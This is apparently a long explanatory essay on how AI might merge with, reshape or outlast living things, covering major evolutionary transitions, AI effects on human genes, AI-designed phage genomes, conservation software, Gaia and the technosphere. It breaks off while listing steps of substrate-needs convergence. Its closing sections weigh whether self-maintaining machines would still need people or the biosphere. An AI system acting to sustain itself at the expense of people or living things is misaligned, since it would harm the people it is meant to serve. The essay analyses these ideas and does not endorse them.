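Rainey and Hochberg admit that the comparison with the cell is imperfect. Both of the original microbes had long lines of ancestors, whereas people built AI. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) therefore describes another way for a new individual to arise. In an autogenic transition, a lineage makes a new component itself, parents begin passing it on to their offspring, and eventually the combination reproduces and evolves as one unit.

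Many animals make things that affect their own evolution without going through such a transition. Rainey's 2025 draft of the paper gives beaver dams, termite mounds and cities as examples. A dam affects which beavers survive, and it may outlast the animals that built it. But young beavers that leave home build a new dam on a new stream, and that dam does not inherit features of their parents' dam, such as an unusually good spillway. The dam remains part of the environment because beavers and dams do not form a single lineage that passes on the traits of both.

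Peroxisomes, small compartments in which cells break down fats, come closer. The cell builds them from proteins encoded in its own nucleus and passes them on when it divides. But they have no DNA and no interests that could conflict with the cell's. Language also comes close, because almost every child acquires one and human society depends on it, but it does not exist apart from its speakers.

A component can also break away from the lineage that made it. One contagious dog tumour descends from the cells of a single animal that lived thousands of years ago, and its cells have passed from dog to dog ever since. Rainey uses such cancers to show that a new evolving lineage can start inside an organism and live at its expense. So the fact that people made AI does not guarantee that it will remain part of them or serve them.

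The 2026 paper also clears up an ambiguity in the earlier ones. In 2023 the proposed individual was one person with one device, but in 2025 it was many people organised around a shared AI. A single worldwide AI would have no population of rivals and would leave no offspring. Rainey now says that such a system could change which people have children, but would not by itself create a new individual. That would require either AI systems to reproduce and form lasting partnerships with people, or children to inherit their parents' AI.

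Companies might provide a quicker way. They vary and compete, but seldom reproduce. Rainey suggests that a company could encode its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and recruit staff there. The new business would resemble its parent, and the market would favour those that left the most successful copies. Restaurant chains already do something like this with manuals, and AI could make the copying faster and more exact.

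This seems more plausible than a law about children's devices, because companies have a reason to do it and a generation could last months instead of decades. But the staff would be more like gut bacteria than mitochondria, because each new business would recruit them from its surroundings, and they could leave, work elsewhere and have children regardless of how the business did. The new individual might therefore consist of the AI and the organisation, with people as replaceable staff.

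Biologists call a merger between unrelated partners "egalitarian", but the partners need not end up equal. Rainey warns that people could be in the mitochondrion's position, essential to the whole but under the other partner's control. Starting the process would not protect them, because selection on the whole favours whatever arrangement leaves the most copies. All this is conditional on a transition happening, which the paper does not predict, as the Max Planck Society stresses in *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

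### Have people and machines merged already?

In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas sees AI as the latest in a long series of mergers. Farming tied people to their crops and animals. City life made them so specialised that most could no longer survive alone. Steam engines then supplied energy from coal, much as mitochondria supply energy to cells, and the population grew rapidly. Electricity let people coordinate trains, markets and news over long distances, as the first nervous systems coordinated bodies. AI adds machines that can do some of the complex modelling that only brains did before.

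To show how far the dependence has gone, Agüera y Arcas imagines a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would destroy most of the country's electronics but damage nothing else on the ground. In 1924, when half of American homes had no electricity, this would not have been a catastrophe. Today, water pumps, farms, lorries and refineries would stop, and many people would soon die. Such a loss would hardly affect the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with food.

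The example is strong evidence of dependence, but the narrow test also requires the whole to reproduce. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, points out that a society's members can become inseparable without the society becoming able to reproduce. Agüera y Arcas compares city dwellers with the cells of a body, since neither can survive alone. But a New Yorker can move to Lagos and raise a family there, whereas a liver cell has no equivalent way to leave and reproduce.

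Nejad Kourki draws on the biologist Daniel McShea, who distinguishes success through persistence, through growth and through reproduction. Only reproduction, with many offspring that differ slightly from their parents, can build complex adaptations, and societies succeed mostly by lasting and growing. New York, for example, has grown enormously but has not produced new cities that inherited its features. Nejad Kourki still thinks that human history may contain major transitions in the broad sense, which fits Agüera y Arcas's series much better than the narrow one does.

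### Does a child inherit a parent's AI?

For a person and an AI system, the narrow test is whether the two reproduce together. Rainey sees the beginnings of this in parents who hand down their phones with the apps still on them, or share their subscriptions. But a phone rarely lasts long enough to reach a grandchild. If a company releases a major model twice a year, it will replace its model about 60 times in the 30 years between a person's birth and their child's. Old conversations, preferences and records could last that long, so a child would be most likely to inherit those.

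An assistant that leads its users to have more children would spread much further if those children inherited it. Suppose half of all families use assistant A and half use assistant B, and that A leads its users to have 2.2 children on average instead of 2.0. If every child receives a copy of the parents' assistant, A's share rises to 52.4% in the next generation and reaches 90% after about 23 generations, or almost 700 years. If only one child in ten inherits the parents' assistant and the rest choose between the two at random, A's share never rises above 50.3%, because the random choices remove most of the gain in each generation.

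Rainey describes transitions between people and AI as "imminently realizable". A government could impose the scaffold within a few years, but selection on families would take centuries unless some combinations of people and AI had far more children than others. AI would change much faster, because companies or other AI systems would redesign it. These changes might well make people more dependent on AI, but they would not come from selection on people and AI as a unit.

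People and AI assistants also fail to meet West and colleagues' conditions. A company can make a million copies of an assistant without any of its users having a child, and people can have children without an assistant. Their interests can also conflict. A companion chatbot that keeps a lonely user at home every evening earns its company more in subscriptions but may make the user less likely to meet a partner. *Buchnera* could not gain by reducing the aphid's reproduction, because it is passed on only through the aphid's offspring.

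Surveys could show whether any of this is changing by comparing the AI systems used by parents and their grown-up children with those used by unrelated people of the same ages in the same country. If the family resemblance was strong, researchers could check whether people who used particular systems had larger or smaller families. At present, children's AI probably resembles their classmates' more than their parents'. Any genetic effects on people would be a separate matter.

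### A shared mind without shared descent

People who talk about merging with AI usually mean thinking together with it, not reproducing with it. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes an evolutionary individual, which is a unit of selection, from a cognitive individual, which maintains and revises its knowledge as a single system. Many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals but not cognitive ones. The reverse is also possible. A childless person might think so closely with an AI that the two formed one mind, but the partnership would end when the person died, leaving nothing for natural selection to act on.

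Shi describes five levels of integration:

1. using AI as a tool for separate tasks
2. relying on it to organise or retrieve information
3. forming stable routines in which each side regularly responds to the other
4. building up shared records, so that what happens next depends on their history together
5. jointly maintaining memories of events, which both sides can use for many purposes and correct in the light of the person's goals

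The second level is common today, the third is emerging, and the fourth is possible with some AI agents. Nobody has established a case of the fifth. An indispensable AI may still be an outside aid, as a navigation app is for a driver who would be lost without it. Stronger evidence of the fifth level would be a person's recollections changing the AI's record, and the AI's reminders measurably changing what the person later remembered or concluded. The effect would have to carry over between kinds of task, and the person would have to remain able to correct mistakes. Researchers could test for all of this within a few years, whereas selection on families would take generations to detect.

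### The "next stage of evolution"

Popular writing often treats AI as the next step on an evolutionary ladder. Slashdot's *Could AI and Tech Advancements Bring a New Era of Evolution?* quotes a Columbia University professor of religion who writes, "I do not think human beings are the last stage in the evolutionary process." Even the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology introduced Rainey and Hochberg's paper by asking whether the "next major step in evolution" had begun.

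Evolution has no stages in this sense. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies under present conditions, which may be something simpler. Tapeworms have lost their guts, mitochondria have lost most of their genes, and many of the programs in Tierra became shorter. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith began their article on the major transitions by saying there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time. The transitions also follow no timetable. Multicellular life has arisen at least 25 times, but all complex cells appear to descend from a single merger. No one can therefore predict from past transitions which one will come next, or whether there will be another.

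Transitions also don't normally replace what came before. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* explains that simpler and more complex forms of life come to coexist. Bacteria are still everywhere about two billion years after complex cells appeared, and most bee species are still solitary. Machines might one day replace people, but that would be an extinction like any other, and calling it a stage of evolution would not make it more likely.

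The phrase also fails as a justification. If something spread by natural selection, that explains why it is common but gives no reason to help it. The chytrid fungus has spread widely by infecting frogs, but conservationists who try to save the frogs are not holding back progress.

Michael Hochberg offers a milder reassurance, saying that many transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. This is true of cells, but cells had no plans of their own to give up. Rainey wrote in 2023 that a human society organised like a beehive, with one reproductive line and everyone else serving it, would be "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people today. Such a society might be complex and stable, but most of its members would have good reason to want to live in a different one.

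## How would machine agents change the evolution of living things?

Machines can change how living things evolve without merging with them or having any goals. For thirty years from 1982, the biologists Charles Brown and Mary Bomberger Brown counted the cliff swallows that cars killed near the birds' nesting sites in Nebraska. The number killed each year fell sharply, although the swallow population grew and traffic did not fall. The dead birds had longer wings than the living ones, and the population's wings became shorter over time. Shorter wings probably help a swallow turn quickly. The cars seem to have favored shorter-winged birds, as a new predator might, though there may have been other causes.

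Machine agents could change the conditions that organisms live in. They could also affect evolution more deliberately, by designing new genomes or deciding which species get land and protection.

### Niche construction

Niche construction occurs when organisms change their own environment, or that of other species, in ways that alter natural selection. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) note in *An introduction to niche construction theory* that this does not always lead to evolution. To show that it has, researchers need evidence that a population evolved in response. The changes can also outlast the organisms that made them, as beaver dams often do, and affect which of those organisms' descendants survive.

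The best-studied human example is dairy farming. After weaning, most people, like other mammals, gradually lose the ability to digest lactose, the main sugar in milk. About a third of people keep it for life, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) reports that the genetic variant responsible in Europeans was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe. So people took up dairying first, and the supply of milk then favoured those who could digest it. According to *The Niche Construction Perspective*, many biologists had long assumed that the ability to digest milk came first.

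This was fast by the standards of human evolution. A variant that rose from 1% to 50% in 7,000 years, or 280 generations, would need an advantage of about 1.7% per generation.

Kasser, Lala and colleagues note in *Not by Selection Alone* (2025) that selection for the genetic variant that lets adults digest lactose does not seem to match how much milk people used in different times and places. Some populations fermented their milk into yogurt, which contains less lactose, so they needed the variant less. Technology can thus create a selection pressure and relieve it. AI could do both, for example by distracting people who are easily distracted and then reminding them of what they forgot.

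For now, AI affects selection mostly as part of human niche construction, because people decide what to build and where to use it. AI agents would become a separate influence to the extent that they made those decisions without human review.

### Brooks on human evolution

Rob Brooks has written the most detailed account of how AI might affect human genes, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?*, published in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* in 2024. Brooks doubts that current AI trends amount to a major transition. The paper leaves aside extinction and enslavement and considers everyday use. *Smaller brains?* (Brooks 2024), an article about the paper, compares AI's possible influence on human evolution to the origin of dogs. People chased away or killed the more aggressive wolves that came near them, and so began to domesticate the rest without intending to.

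Brooks predicts that AI may make human brains smaller. Large heads make birth more dangerous, and Brooks thinks that brains have already shrunk over recent millennia because writing and shared knowledge reduced how much each person had to remember. AI could reduce it further. But anthropologists disagree about whether brains shrank. Some date the shrinkage to the last 3,000 years, while Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski re-analysed the measurements in 2022 and found none. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* explains that Caesarean sections have made large heads less dangerous at birth. This weakens one advantage of a small brain.

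Any such change would be slow. *Pan-Evo* suggests that it could take thousands of generations, because variants for small brains are usually rare and have an effect only in people who inherit two copies. That may be too slow, since brain size also depends on many common variants with tiny effects. For traits of this kind, breeders use a simple equation:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential.

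Heritability is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from inherited genetic differences. The selection differential is the gap between the average parent, counted once per child, and the average member of the population. Multiplying the two gives the expected change per generation. If parents' brains were 1 cubic centimetre smaller than average and heritability were 0.8, brains would shrink by 0.8 cubic centimetres per generation. Losing 100 cubic centimetres, about 7% of a typical brain, would take 125 generations, or roughly 3,100 years, of sustained selection.

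Other predictions concern attention and mood. Brooks compares social media to a helpful partner that became a parasite, because it began by keeping people in touch and now takes time that many need for sleep and company. If this affects who survives and has children, people might evolve more resistance to material designed to make them angry. Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways* lists personality types and susceptibility to mood disorders among the traits Brooks expects selection to act on.

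AI could affect mating more directly, through dating apps and through chatbots that act as friends or lovers. Brooks thinks AI companions are probably already affecting who finds a partner. Over many generations, people might become warier of anyone they meet on a screen, or they might feel less lonely without human company and so become more solitary.

Even a large effect on behaviour would produce little genetic change if each gene had only a small influence on that behaviour. Suppose that 10% of people become so attached to a chatbot that they have one child on average instead of two, and that a genetic variant raises the chance of this from 10% to 11%. People without the variant then have 1.90 children on average and carriers have 1.89. At that rate, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers would take about 130 generations, or 3,300 years, to halve. The chatbots would have lowered birth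 rates long before anyone could detect a genetic change.

Family size is harder to predict. The Institute for Family Studies, an American research group that promotes marriage, points to Brazilian soap operas, which showed small families and led viewers to have fewer children. It also mentions the idea that smartphones lowered birth rates after 2007, though the financial crisis began at the same time. The economist Alícia Adserà reports that automation and digital work have mixed effects on fertility, which vary with education and with how many children people already have. A fall in the average birth rate amounts to natural selection only if it is larger for people with some genes than with others.

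Ancient DNA gives some idea of how strongly culture has shaped human genes in the past. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied almost 16,000 genomes and found 479 variants that selection had favoured or opposed over the past 10,000 years, whereas earlier work on Europeans had found only 21, as ScienceAlert reports. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, sees this as confirmation that human evolution has accelerated. Technology therefore does not necessarily protect people from natural selection. But according to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, nobody yet knows what made each variant useful, so farming may not explain all of them.

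Selection accounted for only about 2% of the changes in gene frequencies, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Natural selection is accelerating, massive DNA study finds*. Most of the rest came from migration, mixing between populations and chance. Kasser and colleagues argue that culture affects these processes too. In their example, the Kula ring, a network whose members sailed between islands to exchange gifts, may have shaped genetic patterns in Melanesia. A dating app that introduced people from distant places could have a similar effect, beginning with the first children of the couples it matched. AI may therefore change human gene pools sooner by influencing who meets whom than by favouring particular genes.

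Brooks expects AI's genetic effects to be small compared with its immediate effects on people's lives and culture, but warns that such predictions are very likely to be wrong. This modest conclusion seems right, since the proposed mechanisms are plausible but none has yet been shown to produce an evolutionary response, the last of Laland and colleagues' tests.

### Genomes written by AI

Machines can also supply the variants that selection acts on. A genome language model is trained to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot's model predicts the next piece of text. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* describes Evo, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.7 million microbial genomes. Its successor, Evo 2, was also trained on plant and animal DNA, according to Ozkan (2026) in *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first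 time*.

Early machine-generated genomes were unconvincing. Ratcliff (2024), in *Transformer model generated bacteriophage genomes are compositionally distinct from natural sequences*, examined 1,002 genomes that an older model had generated. They were meant to be bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria, but existed only as computer files. Standard software classified only 58% as viral, and a simple detector could recognise 93% as artificial.

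In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported the first working phages with complete AI-written genomes. *Science* published the study in August 2026. The team used both Evo models to generate thousands of candidate genomes and chose nearly 300 to build. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they assembled 285, and that 16 of these (about 6%) produced viruses that reproduced and killed bacteria. Some outcompeted ΦX174, the natural phage on which the team had based the project. A mixture of the new phages also killed bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174.

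People still chose the phage, trained the model further on related viruses, supplied a fragment of DNA to start from, decided which candidates to build, and built and tested them. Brian Hie, who led the work, told the Spanish broadcaster laSexta that the model wrote each genome from beginning to end and that the team added nothing. Peter Koo, a biologist who was not involved, told Nature that Evo could not yet design viruses without the team's guidance and filtering. Both statements can be true, because the team rejected most of the sequences but did not edit any.

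How new the viruses are is disputed. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the project to training a model on many copies of one famous poem, giving it the opening line and then announcing that it can write poetry. The criticism is fair insofar as the model reworked a known virus rather than inventing a new kind. But the model did more than copy, since the most unusual of the 16 viruses differs from its closest known relative in about 7% of its DNA letters. Another has a DNA-packaging protein from a distant branch of phages, according to *Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management*.

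The evidence of novelty is better for single genes. Merchant, King and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, gave Evo the kind of DNA that usually surrounds genes with a particular function. The model then generated genes to fit, and some worked although they were unlike known natural ones. Designing a whole genome is harder because many genes have to work together. Genomes for larger organisms are a long way off, since the human genome has three billion letters of DNA and ΦX174 has only about 5,400.

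### Design, mutation and breeding

Random mutations occur whether or not they will work. Experiments on the virus ΦX174 have found that roughly one random change in five is fatal. If that rate holds and the changes act independently, a genome with 100 of them still works with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. Natural lineages do accumulate hundreds of changes, because selection removes the failures along the way, but every ancestor has to be able to reproduce. A model that designs genomes can make all the changes at once. It avoids most of the fatal ones because it has learned which genetic letters tend to occur together in viruses that survived, so it depends on billions of years of natural selection.

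Breeders also know what they want, but they have to work with variants that already exist and parents that can mate. A wheat breeder can't cross wheat with a jellyfish. Genetic engineers can move a gene between such species, but they usually need some idea of what it does. Researchers can use a genome model to generate hundreds of changes whose individual effects nobody understands, then test whether the result works. This makes design faster but makes it harder to check the result for unwanted effects.

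Once a designed phage begins to reproduce, it mutates and competes like any other. The effect of AI design on evolution will therefore depend on whether its products last outside the laboratory. Even medical phages that don't last could affect evolution indirectly by changing which bacteria survive. Hie expects bacteria to have more trouble evolving resistance to a mixture of different phages than to a single one. If some did evolve it, the model could generate another mixture, and the bacteria would be evolving against phages that could be redesigned within weeks.

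Evo is a tool, since it writes sequences on request and does not adjust its actions to laboratory results. An AI agent could use Evo to design sequences, choose among them and order the DNA from a company. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University want the law to require these companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, Xinhua reports. Such a rule would work whether a person or a machine placed the order.

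### Who gets the land?

People have changed the living world most through how they used land and which animals they kept. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. The Weizmann Institute's *Protecting Our Planet* puts the present figures at 60 million tonnes for wild mammals and 1.1 billion for people and domesticated ones. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports that the wild share has fallen from about half to about 5%. Whales and other sea mammals make up most of what remains, so the share on land is closer to 2%.

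Few people wanted to change which wild species thrive. Farmers wanted meat, milk and wool, and livestock now occupy more than a quarter of the Earth's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. Some wild species have done well too. Scientific American reports that ten species account for about 40% of the weight of wild land mammals, and four of the ten are deer. Wild boar have benefited because people removed the wolves that ate them. But *Circling the drain* counts almost 700 vertebrate species that have gone extinct, at least in the wild, in about 520 years, and assumes that many smaller animals have vanished unrecorded.

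Some farmers who want weeds killed already let robots decide which plants are weeds. The robots use cameras to tell weeds from crops and kill the weeds with lasers or a precise dose of herbicide. Farm workers have made the same judgement for thousands of years, and weeds evolved in response. In Asia, barnyard grass came to look so much like young rice that people weeding by hand often missed it. Robots would probably select for weeds that their software mistakes for crops, and these might look nothing like crops to a person. Because many weeds produce a new generation every year, this could happen within decades.

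Software can also help people decide which habitats to protect. In 2022 Daniele Silvestro and colleagues described CAPTAIN, a program that learns in simulations which areas to protect on a limited budget. People choose what it should maximise, and that choice can matter more than how well the program achieves it. Suppose only one of two forests can be protected, and one has forty common species while the other has three that live nowhere else. A program set to maximise the number of species protected would choose the first forest, but one set to minimise extinctions would choose the second.

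Relying on a single system would create a further risk. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that copies of an AI share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can affect all of them at once. Suppose a rare frog lives only in three reserves, and each manager has a 10% chance of overlooking it and letting someone drain its pond. If the managers make their mistakes independently, the frog dies out one time in 1,000. If all three rely on an AI system that is wrong only 1% of the time but makes the same mistake everywhere, the frog dies out one time in 100, which is ten times as often even though the system makes a tenth as many mistakes as each manager. Conservation agencies could reduce this risk by using several unrelated systems or having local experts check the results.

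AI could also affect wildlife by changing what people eat. If it helped make meat grown from cells as cheap as beef, farmers would keep far fewer cattle. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* cites estimates that such meat could free up to 99% of the land now used for livestock. Wild animals would benefit only if nobody found another profitable use for that land. An AI system that managed land for the highest return would probably find one, as human land managers usually have.

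Decisions about land can take effect without new genes, and a species they eliminate can't evolve back. The evidence that such decisions matter is much stronger than the evidence for Brooks's predictions, because people have already reshaped the living world by making them. It is less certain how many of these decisions people will hand over to machines.

### Faster than genes can follow

A variant with a 5% advantage takes about 95 generations to rise from 1% to 50% of a population. The time this takes varies enormously between species:

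| Organism | Approximate generation | Time for 95 generations |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in a laboratory | 30 minutes | 2 days |
| Fruit fly | 2 weeks | Under 4 years |
| House mouse | 3 months | 24 years |
| Dairy cow | 5 years | 475 years |
| Human | 25 years | Almost 2,400 years |

Microbes, insects and weeds could adapt to a world full of machines while people remained genetically almost the same. Technology would also keep changing. If an app gave carriers of a rare variant a 1% advantage and lasted 50 years, the variant's share would rise only from 1% to 1.02%, and the next app might favour different people.

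Culture can change faster than genes. Pedreschi (2025) describes a loop in which people's choices become training data for recommendation systems, which then influence their next choices. One cycle can take only days. *Becoming human in the age of AI* argues that the abilities that let people settle every continent will also shape how they adapt to AI. These include learning and cooperation, which work within a lifetime.

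When conditions change faster than genes, animals often keep doing what used to work. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest horizon, which was once nearly always the sea but may now be a brightly lit hotel. People who confide in a chatbot because it responds like a friend may be making a similar mistake, though people can notice the mistake and change their habits.

Human genes could change faster if people altered them on purpose. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* calls this "intentional evolution", to distinguish it from side effects such as those of caesareans. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. Suppose 1% of people have a particular gene variant. If doctors gave it to another 1% of babies, its share would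 almost double in one generation, while natural selection with a 1% advantage would raise it to 1.01%. AI that made such editing safe and cheap could therefore affect human genes far more than the everyday uses of AI that Brooks describes, but parents and governments would first have to allow it.

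## What could machine agents do to the planet, and would they need its living things?

Organisms have to adapt to the planet they live on, but a few have also changed it for everything else, and cyanobacteria changed it the most. Earlier microbes also captured sunlight, but they needed hydrogen, sulphur compounds or dissolved iron, which were scarce in most places. Cyanobacteria evolved a way to use water instead and released oxygen as waste. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (Frank, Alberti and Kleidon, 2017) cites an estimate that photosynthesis before this change produced only about 5% as much organic matter as it does today.

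At first, iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes reacted with the oxygen as fast as it appeared. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to appear faster than they could remove it, and it built up in the air. Oxygen damages cells that have no defence against it, so many microbes lost most of their habitat. Their descendants survive in places such as deep mud and animal guts. Oxygen also destroys methane, a strong greenhouse gas, which may be why ice spread over much of the planet around that time. Much later, animals came to depend on oxygen, because a cell gets about fifteen times as much usable energy from sugar with it as without it.

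Nobody knows how many species died, since microbes leave few fossils. But cyanobacteria show that organisms can transform a planet through their waste alone, without intelligence or any conflict with the species they harm. That transformation took many millions of years, whereas human industry has raised carbon dioxide in the air by about half since 1750. Machines that expanded faster than today's industry would leave other species even less time to adapt.

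### The technosphere

Peter Haff of Duke University argued in 2014 that human planning and management set industry apart from bacteria less than people think. He described the technosphere as a geological phenomenon with its own dynamics, in which people are working parts alongside tractors, computers and office memos. People in a large city who disapprove of lorries still depend on them for nearly all their food, and to pay for it, most people do jobs that keep the whole system running. Haff concluded that individuals have almost no influence on the technosphere at the scale that matters to the planet.

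*The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (Donges, Lucht and colleagues, 2017) accepts that technology limits people's choices. For example, a company that has paid for a coal plant wants to recover the cost, so it resists closing the plant early. But the paper argues that Haff overstates this, because people also act together through governments and treaties. Its examples are Germany's decision to give up nuclear power and the worldwide ban on CFCs, the refrigerator gases that damaged the ozone layer.

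Some evidence supports Haff too. Donges and colleagues mention World3, a 1972 computer model of population, industry, farming, resources and pollution. The model includes no decision-making planner, yet it has tracked real resource use closely since the early 1970s. This shows that nobody has yet changed the overall course very much, but it is weak evidence that nobody could. The two bans show that people can remove a particular technology, at least when they have a replacement, but total energy use kept growing through both.

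Haff also proposed a "rule of provision", under which the technosphere has to keep most people alive and fit to work because it cannot function without them. Haff was writing about people and their tools, and the rule would no longer apply if machines took over the work and learned to build and repair themselves. The technosphere could then continue without providing food, clean water or a mild climate for anyone.

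### Planets with life and planets with technology

Frank and colleagues compare planets by how much free energy, meaning energy that can do work, each kind of process makes available:

| Class | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | No atmosphere | Mercury, the Moon |
| II | An atmosphere but no life | Venus, Mars |
| III | Life that hardly affects the planet | Perhaps the Earth before oxygen |
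| IV | Life that strongly affects the whole planet | The Earth after oxygen |
| V | A technological species that shapes energy flows and can last | None known |

They place the present Earth between Classes IV and V. People already have a planetary influence, but probably not one they can sustain.

Solar panels are central to Class V because they turn part of the sunlight into electricity before it becomes heat. When sunlight warms the ground instead, most of its capacity to do work is lost, and the winds that the warmth drives recover only a little. Frank and colleagues calculate that covering the Sahara with panels of 20% efficiency would generate 360 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), about 16 times what people use now. The desert covers 9 million square kilometres and receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre on average. If people watered it and grew plants there instead,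 the plants would store about 27 TW, and desalinating enough seawater would take between 1.3 and 5 TW of that.

They think a civilisation can last only by cooperating with the living world, so they describe Class V as a kind of biosphere. This does not follow from their energy figures. A lifeless planet covered in solar panels and robots would have an enormous supply of free energy. The arguments below differ on whether such a planet could last.

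In *Intelligence as a planetary process* (2022), Frank, David Grinspoon and Sara Walker asked whether a planet as a whole could be intelligent, meaning that knowledge spread across it guides what happens to it. They described four stages. Life is at first too sparse to regulate the planet (an immature biosphere) and later helps keep it habitable (a mature biosphere). Technology then changes the planet without controlling the effects (an immature technosphere), and might eventually keep them within safe limits (a mature technosphere). They placed Earth in the third stage.

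The ozone treaty shows what the fourth stage might look like. James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, invented a detector sensitive enough to find traces of CFCs in the air over the open ocean. Chemists worked out what the gases did to ozone, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Information about the whole planet changed what people did to it. Calling this the planet's intelligence is a stretch, since particular people did the measuring and negotiating. The framework also does not specify who or what a mature technosphere would keep alive.

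### Gaia and the Novacene

Lovelock is better known for the Gaia hypothesis, which he developed in the 1970s with the American microbiologist Lynn Margulis. It holds that living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps the Earth fit for life. Appleyard, in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, describes Daisyworld, the computer model that won over some sceptics. Lovelock and Andrew Watson published it in 1983. In the model, an imaginary planet circles a star of changing brightness. Black daisies absorb light and warm their surroundings, while white daisies reflect it and cool them. As the star brightens, white daisies spread and cool the planet. As it dims, black daisies spread and warm it. The temperature stays fairly steady, although no daisy is trying to control it.

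Biologists objected that such regulation could not evolve. Natural selection needs a population, and there is no population of Earths from which the badly regulated ones have died out. The Daisyworld model partly resolves this objection, because selection among daisies is enough to regulate the planet's temperature. But the model works only because the colour that helps a daisy also moves the temperature towards what daisies need. Cyanobacteria suggest that traits that help an organism don't always stabilise its environment, since the oxygen they released poisoned many of their neighbours and may have frozen much of the planet.

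In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock applied his Gaia hypothesis to AI. He expected electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, to develop from present AI and become far more intelligent than people. *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, argues that people need not fear cyborgs because they too will need the organic world to keep the Earth cool. Lovelock thought this shared need would prevent a war between people and machines.

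In another extract, *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock argues that the Earth could become too hot even for silicon-based intelligence to survive. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and life has compensated by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Much of that carbon is now in rock, such as the chalk cliffs of southern England, which consist of the shells of tiny sea organisms. Lovelock says an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could stop this removal while the planet was already warm. Warmer seas would put more water vapour into the air, which would trap heat and warm the seas further. Above an average of 47°C, he expects an irreversible slide towards conditions like those on Venus. He adds that the Earth, now at about 15°C, is very unlikely to get that hot in the imaginable future.

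### Could machines keep cool without life?

Lovelock seems to be right that life cools the Earth. Rain and carbon dioxide slowly break down rock, and this process, called weathering, removes the gas from the air. Plants and microbes speed it up. In 1989 David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk calculated how warm the Earth would be without them. If life makes weathering 10 times faster, a lifeless Earth would be about 15°C warmer than today, with an average temperature of about 30°C. If life makes it 100 times faster, the Earth would be about 30°C warmer, with an average of about 45°C. At 1,000 times faster, it would be about 45°C warmer, with an average of about 60°C. Only this last average is clearly above Lovelock's limit.

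Machines can also stand more heat than people. Ordinary computer chips often run at 80°C or more. NASA engineers have kept simple silicon carbide circuits working for three weeks in a chamber that reproduced conditions on the surface of Venus, at about 460°C. Advanced chips could not survive that heat, and cooling any data centre gets harder as the air warms. Machines would therefore have good reason to prefer a cool planet, but they could tolerate one far too hot for forests or people.

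Machines could also cool the planet by reflecting or blocking more sunlight. The Earth reflects about 29% of the sunlight that reaches it. Raising this to 30% would remove about 3.4 watts per square metre, enough to offset roughly 140 million years of the Sun's brightening. Sulphur from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo formed a haze that cooled the planet by about half a degree. Machines could make a similar haze, but they would have to keep renewing it, since Pinatubo's cleared within a few years. A sunshade in space would last longer, but it would need an area of at least 1.3 million square kilometres to block 1% of the Earth's sunlight. That is far beyond present engineering, but perhaps not beyond machines that had millions of years to build it.

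Living things repair themselves, so machines would not have to maintain them. Destroying them quickly would also be risky, since plants and soils hold more than twice as much carbon as the air. But they take up land that machines could use. By Frank and colleagues' figures, the Sahara would yield about 13 times as much energy under solar panels as under plants. An AI system that valued living things only for their cooling would have to weigh that cooling against the electricity it could generate on the same land.

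A bigger gap in the argument is that plankton, forests and soil microbes do most of the cooling, so machines could protect those without protecting people. Appleyard reports that Lovelock expected the machines to preserve biological life, including people. Machines that want to avoid heat also wouldn't necessarily want 15°C. Data centres are cheaper to cool in cold air, and solar panels work slightly better in it, so machines might prefer an ice age. Lovelock says that they will need organic life "initially at least". His argument gives some reason to expect machines to preserve the living world while they have no substitute for it, but very little reason to expect them to preserve it after that.

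### Substrate-needs convergence

The philosopher Forrest Landry also starts from what machines physically need, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The theory is called substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the material that a system consists of. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a 2024 essay, sets out the reasoning in nine steps, which reduce to six:

1. No system can foresee all the effects of repairing, changing and copying its own parts.
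2. Some unforeseen changes will make parts better at lasting, growing or multiplying.
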